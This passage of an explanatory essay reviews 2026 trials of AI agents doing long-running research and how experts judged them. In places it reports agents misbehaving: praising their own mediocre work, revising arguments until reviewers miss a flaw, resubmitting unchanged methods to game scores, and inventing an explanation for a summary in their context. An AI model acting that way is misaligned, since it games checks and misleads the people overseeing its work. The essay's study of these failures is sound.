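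The agent could also compare its results with those of CLASS, an established program for the same calculations. Within a few days, its main results agreed with CLASS to within 1%. The agent made some elementary mistakes and spent hours on bugs that a cosmologist would have spotted at once. For a while it tested the program with only one set of inputs, so it missed errors that appeared with others. The finished program wasn't accurate enough in every case for professional use.

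This approach lets long research continue after an agent's context ends, helps later agents avoid old mistakes, and lets anyone recover an earlier version if a change turns out badly. But Mishra-Sharma says that such work currently depends on the agent being able to tell whether it is making progress. Without a test, a progress file can preserve a lot of work in the wrong direction. CLASS provided a test for the solver, but an open question has no finished answer to compare with, and someone still looking for the right question may not know what a good answer would look like.

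### Can written criteria replace a test?

Anthropic has also tried long-running agents on visual design, where no program can check whether the result is good. It reported in a March 2026 post that agents confidently praised their own mediocre designs. A separate agent therefore judged the designs, using written criteria for quality, originality, craft and function. Making this agent critical was much easier than making the designing agent critical of its own work.

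In one trial, the agents designed a website for a Dutch art museum. The first nine versions led to a polished but conventional page. In the tenth, the designing agent abandoned that page and built a three-dimensional room where visitors walk through doorways to other galleries. So repeated criticism can lead to something like a reframing, even without a pass-or-fail test.

Somebody had to write the criteria, and the wording influenced the results. The phrase "museum quality" pushed the designs towards a similar style. For research, the equivalent would be criteria for an interesting question or a promising concept. Criteria written before the important concept existed might favour work that resembles what is already known.

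The same post comes closer to an ablation than either research paper does. The author had a single agent and a three-agent system, made up of a planner, a builder and a tester, each create a program for making video games. The three-agent system cost over 20 times as much, but its game worked and the single agent's didn't. Later the author removed parts of the system one at a time. With Claude Opus 4.6, the builder no longer needed the project divided into short stages, but the planner was still useful, as was the tester on the hardest parts.

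These observations come from one developer and concern the division of work more than the files, but they suggest that some splitting only compensates for a weakness of current models. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) makes the general point that a harness's assumptions about what a model can't do go out of date as models improve. If so, the argument for many short-lived workers will depend more on supervision, since people may still want to read what the workers send each other.

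### What a summary loses

An agent that works for a long time eventually fills its context. Developers often use compaction, which replaces the long record in the context with a summary so the agent can continue. They can instead start a new agent with an empty context and a file of notes. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish its work too soon as it approached what it judged to be its context limit. Compaction alone didn't solve this, but starting a new agent did. The next model, Opus 4.5, mostly stopped finishing early, and Anthropic went back to compaction.

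Waites describes how a summary can lose an important fact. Someone tells a chatbot, "I have a gambling problem", and then talks about sport for four hours. When the context fills up, the summary is mostly about sport, because nearly all of the conversation was, and it leaves out the gambling problem. When the person then asks for betting tips, the chatbot no longer has the information that should change its answer.

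Research has the same difficulty, because a detail may become important only after someone asks a new question, as the accuracy of Tycho Brahe's measurements did for Kepler.

Waites's partial remedy is pinning, or marking a document so that every compaction keeps it word for word. Pinning works well for things that people already know are important, such as the research objective, but it can't protect a detail that nobody has yet recognised as important. Anthropic similarly says that a model must "decide what’s worth remembering before it knows what’s next".

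Repeated compaction makes the loss worse. If each summary is made from the previous one and has a 90% chance of keeping a particular detail, the chance that the detail survives ten compactions is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A version-control log avoids this because the original remains available, but an agent has to know that there is something to look for.

An agent may not know that its context has been compressed. In a small test, Waites had software compress an agent's context from 3,404 tokens to 541, then asked the agent whether it had experienced compaction. The agent said it hadn't, although the summary was in its context, and invented another explanation for how the summary got there. When Waites added a line to the context stating how many compactions had taken place, the agent answered correctly. Adding a similar line in a research system could at least warn an agent that it is working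 from a summary and that the original may contain more.

### How errors spread

A shared record spreads mistakes as easily as discoveries. One of the refuted statements from Kosmos was that two substances in the brains of mice were very strongly linked. The scientist who checked it thought that an agent had mixed up the values for some of the animals, and found no significant link in the correct data. An agent in a later cycle would have seen only a summary of the result, and such a strong link would be likely to prompt further work.

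Suppose an interpretation depends on four data analyses, each with an 85.5% chance of being right. If their errors are independent, the chance that all four are right is 0.855⁴, or 53%. If the interpretation has a 57.9% chance of following from correct results, the whole argument has about a 31% chance of being sound. The calculation is rough because agents may repeat each other's mistakes, and a conclusion can be true even if the argument for it is faulty.

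Citations help people trace such errors. Every claim in a Kosmos report links to its source, so a reader who doubts one can open the notebook behind it. Ought's persistent workspaces were also meant to mark everything that depended on a corrected answer as stale. Anthropic's video game system was designed to prevent such errors. Its planner described the product only in general terms, because a mistake in a detailed plan would have affected all later work.

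Reviewers can also make an error harder to find. Zheng and colleagues report that when an agent can't repair a flawed argument but must still satisfy the reviewers, it sometimes keeps revising until they miss the flaw. They call this false consensus and say it is relatively rare. If a reviewer has a 10% chance of missing a flaw in each new draft, it has a 65% chance of missing it at least once in ten drafts. More reviewers help only if they tend to miss different things, which is less likely when they are copies of the same model. Sometimes the agents never agree, and their revisions contain more and more invented reasoning. Users learned to recognise these "death spirals" and to trust the results less.

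A project can also seem to confirm its own assumptions. In a run on type 2 diabetes, Kosmos ranked genetic variants with the formula

score = p × (1 + c + e)

where p is the estimated probability that the variant is a cause, c counts the kinds of data that agree on the direction of its effect, and e counts other supporting evidence. One point of e is for a type of laboratory evidence called ChIP-seq. Mitchener and colleagues report that the top fifth of the ranking had ChIP-seq support 3.3 times as often as the bottom fifth, and take this as confirmation that the ranking works. But the formula gives extra points for exactly this support, so one would expect to find more of it at the top even if the ranking were no good at identifying causes. The score then led Kosmos to concentrate on a single variant for much of the run. Other databases gave some support to that choice, and they are better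 evidence because the formula hadn't used them.

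## AI agents given open research questions, and how experts judged the results

The Kosmos and AI co-mathematician teams could choose which successes to describe. In several 2026 trials, the organisers had less room to choose, because they fixed the questions beforehand and reported the failures too.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, ran the trial closest to open-ended research. They gave an AI agent the central question from each of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Neither paper had been published, so the agent couldn't look up the answer. Kirgis and colleagues then asked one of each paper's authors, who had already spent months on the question, to review the agent's work as if for the conference.

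### Two research questions and two rejections

The first question was whether a language model's persona, its stable pattern of behaviour, can be treated as a position in a "trait space" and controlled by changing the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The agent had to find a way to shift particular traits, show whether they were independent, and test whether they affected a behaviour it had not trained for.

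The second question concerned TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Its accuracy can fall unnoticed when new data differ from the examples it was given. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls, but not when the data change in harmless ways. The method also had to use a distinctive feature of models like TabPFN.

Both agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days (including a one-day extension), $3,000 to spend on the model, separate credits for experiments, and full use of a computer with internet access. Each agent could start subagents, keep a research log, and get reviews from a subagent that saw only the finished paper.

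The agents repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People intervened only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for a more readable draft. But the reviewers gave the persona paper 2 out of 6 ("reject") and the TabPFN paper 1 out of 6 ("strong reject").

David Africa, who reviewed the persona paper, thought its five main traits, such as "cheerful" and "verbose", looked hand-picked. The agent had trained the model on text typical of a trait and measured the trait by counting typical words. This test may be circular, like Kosmos's ranking of genetic variants. Viet Nguyen objected most to the TabPFN paper's central conclusion. The agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked well enough, and concluded that no such signal would. Nguyen called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

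### Where the agents went wrong

The agents failed mainly in judgement, not in execution or in their first ideas, which resembled the researchers' own early approaches. They tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped them when the results were disappointing. The persona agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and never tried a fundamentally different one, although it had more than 100 hours left.

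Weak tests can eliminate good ideas. If a test has a 40% chance of detecting a real effect, an agent that tests three sound ideas once each will drop all three about 22% of the time. If the agent records only that the ideas failed, later agents have no reason to try them again.

The agents also made little use of criticism. The AI reviewers raised many of the objections that Africa and Nguyen raised later, and in fifteen rounds of revision the reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and claiming less. The system could find faults in an experiment but not design a better one. (It is hard to tell how discerning the AI reviewers were, since they never saw a good paper.)

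The trial tested reframing only indirectly, because the researchers had already framed both questions. The TabPFN agent changed its question from how to build the alarm to whether anyone could build one, but only because its designs had failed. It had to hand in a paper and couldn't just report that it had found nothing, which may have encouraged the change. In a side comment, Africa wrote that the persona agent had missed the point of Africa's own paper, which was partly to create a space that people could search when training future personas. The agent's instructions didn't mention this purpose, so the agent, like a factored worker, had a question without the reason for asking it.

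Lost memory seems to have mattered less. A software fault forced the TabPFN agent to restart 14 times and the persona agent five times, each time with a pointer to its project files and a short summary of the error. The TabPFN agent ran for an average of under ten hours between restarts and the persona agent for about a day, yet Kirgis and colleagues saw no corresponding difference in the quality of the papers. But both agents also compacted their contexts, and they gradually stopped following rules they had acknowledged early on, such as how long to explore. They rarely asked a subagent with an empty context to start the problem afresh, although its lack of context, usually a disadvantage, might have helped here.

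Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN trial with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own software. This agent found a real dataset with the right kind of change, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and again contributed nothing novel. Two questions are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. Some of the organisers doubt that AI systems will soon start to improve themselves without limit, and acknowledge that this view could have affected how they designed and interpreted the trial.

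### The same model with a score to improve

Opus 4.8 did much better in a trial with a measurable target. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked agents to reduce ten faults in small language models, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The agents proposed training methods, and three to five tests per fault measured the result. The score on each test was

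(result after training − result before) / (perfect result − result before)

so a model that improved from 60% to 80% had closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores, which is zero if any test shows no improvement.

Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent started a new session for every method and read a memory file listing what it had already tried. It could also read a survey of the literature, a leaderboard, and a forum where all five posted their results and code. The agents tried roughly 150 methods per fault, or about 30 each, so sessions averaged about an hour and a half at most.

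The best methods reduced all ten faults and worked on tests the agents had never seen. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas covering seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers couldn't test their ideas and improve them. The agents also had far more attempts, about 150 per fault, compared with four for the researchers. If both sides' ideas had been independent draws from the same distribution, the best of 150 would have beaten the best of four about 97% of the time. The result is therefore better evidence for the value of repeated trial and error than for the quality of the agents' ideas.

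Having a target spared these agents much of the work that Kirgis's agents did badly. They didn't have to decide whether a question was interesting or what evidence would settle it. An agent learned how good a method was soon after about 30 minutes of training, and its next session could start from the best method on the leaderboard. Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from human ideas, and these did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. One likely reason is that people had already made the most important choice when they selected the tests.

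Many problems have no clear score to aim for. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that research on making AI safe includes fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. Agents and people could both miss systematic errors in such work and become falsely confident in its conclusions. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to these tasks. They caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts even though their own tasks had clear scores. In most of these cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of getting a better score by chance.

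The trial also included the kind of ablation that the Kosmos and co-mathematician papers lack. When the agents working on sycophancy couldn't read the forum, their best method closed 17.1% of the gap instead of 23.3%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference may be due to chance. Agents also used the forum to share scores and working code, which a successor can use without understanding why a method works.

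The methods were mostly familiar. On sycophancy, 98% of them trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on earlier published work. Two other agents could test a method only after a novelty judge approved it. The judge scored their winning methods as more novel than the human ideas. In open-ended tests, however, one did much better than the usual kind of method and the other did worse.

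### Four mathematical systems and thirty referees

In June 2026 a group of mathematicians called First Proof tested whether a team of models does better than one strong model. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* that the group collected ten problems from researchers who had solved them in up to eight pages but had not published the solutions. The group gave the problems to OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and to three harnesses from university teams, in which several models worked on a problem together. Each system had up to 24 hours. Thirty mathematicians then refereed the answers without knowing which system had produced them.

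*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. The most successful system, a harness from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, cost $3,186. ChatGPT solved several problems for $117 in a fraction of the time. The most expensive system, a harness from the University of California, Los Angeles, cost nearly $4,800.

These results suggest that added structure can help, but as with the AI co-mathematician, extra computing may explain the gain. For the price of the best harness, the organisers could have run ChatGPT about 27 times. If ChatGPT had a 10% chance of solving a problem, 27 independent attempts would have a 94% chance of including a correct answer. Somebody would still have to recognise that answer, and a well-organised group of models might do that better.

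The referees found the answers surprisingly hard to check. Some were correct but so strange or clunky that a mathematician needed hours to decipher them. Some cited many sources for routine steps but gave little detail on the hardest ones. A later worker could use such a result but would learn little from its proof.

Nikhil Srivastava, one of First Proof's editors, divided research mathematics into asking questions, developing frameworks to answer them, and solving them. He thought AI had so far shown aptitude only for the last. A colleague of his had used AI to generate 100 questions over several months, and one of them was really good.

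### Open problems and a proof checker

FrontierMath Erdős, another Epoch AI benchmark, uses problems that were unsolved when Epoch created it. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website of the questions Paul Erdős posed, chose 68 conjectures that he considered especially interesting and difficult. A system must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, so no referees are needed. However, a system may find a proof and fail to translate it into Lean.

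Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports the first results, from five models that each had $300 and 72 hours per conjecture. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, and the other four models resolved none. In further attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra brought its count to five, at a total cost of over $220,000.

One of these five solutions shows how a new proof can differ from a new concept. In 1931 Erdős considered sets of n whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum, such as {1, 2, 4, 8} and {3, 5, 6, 7}. If N is the largest number in the set, the ratio N/2ⁿ is 8/16 for the first set and 7/16 for the second. Erdős conjectured that this ratio can never fall below some fixed positive number. Mathematicians had already found sets with a ratio of about 0.22, and Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the ratio can be arbitrarily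 small.

Astra's proof constructs the sets from a sequence of matrices. While trying to understand it, Bloom rewrote the argument in terms of lattices (regular grids of points) and found this more natural. Lattices are an old idea, so neither version introduces a new concept. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a small change to existing methods may solve even a famous problem, and that experts need time to tell such a change from a significant new idea. They also stress that the benchmark measures solving problems, not finding them.

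The agents in these attempts could use subagents, persistent memory and a to-do list. On another benchmark of open conjectures, a set-up with these features and a library of mathematical papers was no more accurate than a simple agent with minimal tools. Epoch kept the features in case future models could use them better.

### OpenAI's October manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The manuscripts came from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that by 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures in Epoch's benchmark, many of them in OpenAI's release.

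Most of the manuscripts involved very little division of labour. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, citing Scientific American, reports that nearly every manuscript was the work of a single agent answering a single prompt. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI had used a large swarm of agents a few weeks earlier for its claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem.

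Many of the October results still need checking. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that an independent group of mathematicians that had advised OpenAI on the release did not endorse the findings. OpenAI didn't publish its prompts, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the framing came from people.

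Outside comment on the release has so far focused on correctness and credit. The clearest remarks about concepts concern earlier results. After OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems in August, an expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems* said that machines generally solve well-defined problems whose proofs may share elements with known ones. The expert said it "is quite another matter" for a machine to invent concepts and theoretical frameworks.

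In May, however, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Within a week, human researchers adapted the core technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. The proof therefore supplied a reusable technique as well as a correct answer. Bloom, quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, judges a proof by whether it has taught mathematicians something new about the problem. Assessing hundreds of manuscripts this way may take years.

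### How long the agents worked and what they shared

Few of these agents resembled Ought's fifteen-minute workers.

| Trial | How long one agent worked | What persisted or passed between agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Six days, with 5 or 14 forced restarts as well as compaction | Project files, a research log and subagents' reports |
| Chen and colleagues | One method per session, in a run of up to 48 hours | A memory file, literature survey, forum, code and leaderboard |
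| First Proof | Up to 24 hours | Messages between models in the three harnesses |
| FrontierMath Erdős | Up to 72 hours per conjecture | Memory, a to-do list and subagents' results |
| OpenAI's manuscripts | Computing equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, on average | Usually nothing, since one agent answered one prompt |

Chen's agents most resemble a chain of short-lived workers, and they had the clearest target. The agents with the most open-ended questions could work for hours or days before a restart, but they lacked the judgement to use that time well. Too many other things differed between these two trials to isolate the effect of a short context.

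### Concepts that the models already had

A more basic difficulty with every trial here is that a current language model starts each session with most of the concepts that people have written about, however short its context is. The copies in Yudkowsky's thought experiment know arithmetic but no calculus, so they have to build up calculus through their notes. A current model has already learned calculus in training, and probably Hessian-free optimization too.

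The model's training greatly reduces how much each new session has to catch up on. A note such as "preference optimisation worked better than fine-tuning" is enough for one of Chen's agents because the model already knows both techniques. A person who didn't know them would need a course in machine learning before she could use the note. When the next session does well, it has learned from the note which idea to use, but its understanding of that idea came from training. Such success doesn't show that short-lived workers can build up understanding by writing to each other.

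Sometimes a model's result clearly relies on earlier work. In 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems, but it had only found solutions already in the literature. First Proof's referees saw correct answers that a journal would have rejected for plagiarism, because they followed published work so closely without citing it. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that mathematicians also criticised the academic rigour of OpenAI's August results. Other cases are harder to classify. Terence Tao, quoted by Adamczewski and Bloom, treats contamination by earlier literature as a matter of degree, ranging from reproducing a known solution to combining known techniques in a way that counts as legitimate research.

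This matters for the factored cognition hypothesis and for research that needs a concept nobody has written about. It hardly matters to anyone who only wants results. If training supplies enough concepts, short-lived agents might do a great deal of useful research without forming new ones.

A cleaner test would use a subject absent from the model's training, such as an artificial branch of mathematics. One group of short-lived agents would pass notes to their successors, a second group would start from nothing each time, and a single agent would work with everything in its context. If the agents with notes did as well as the single agent on problems that needed newly formed concepts, the notes would have conveyed the understanding needed. If they did no better than the second group, the notes would not have helped.

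Kirgis and colleagues cite an Epoch experiment in which several leading models, including Opus 4.8, played a complex board game repeatedly and could write down what they had learned. After 30 trials, they still hadn't improved. The models may have left the important lessons out of their notes, or they may have learned nothing worth recording.
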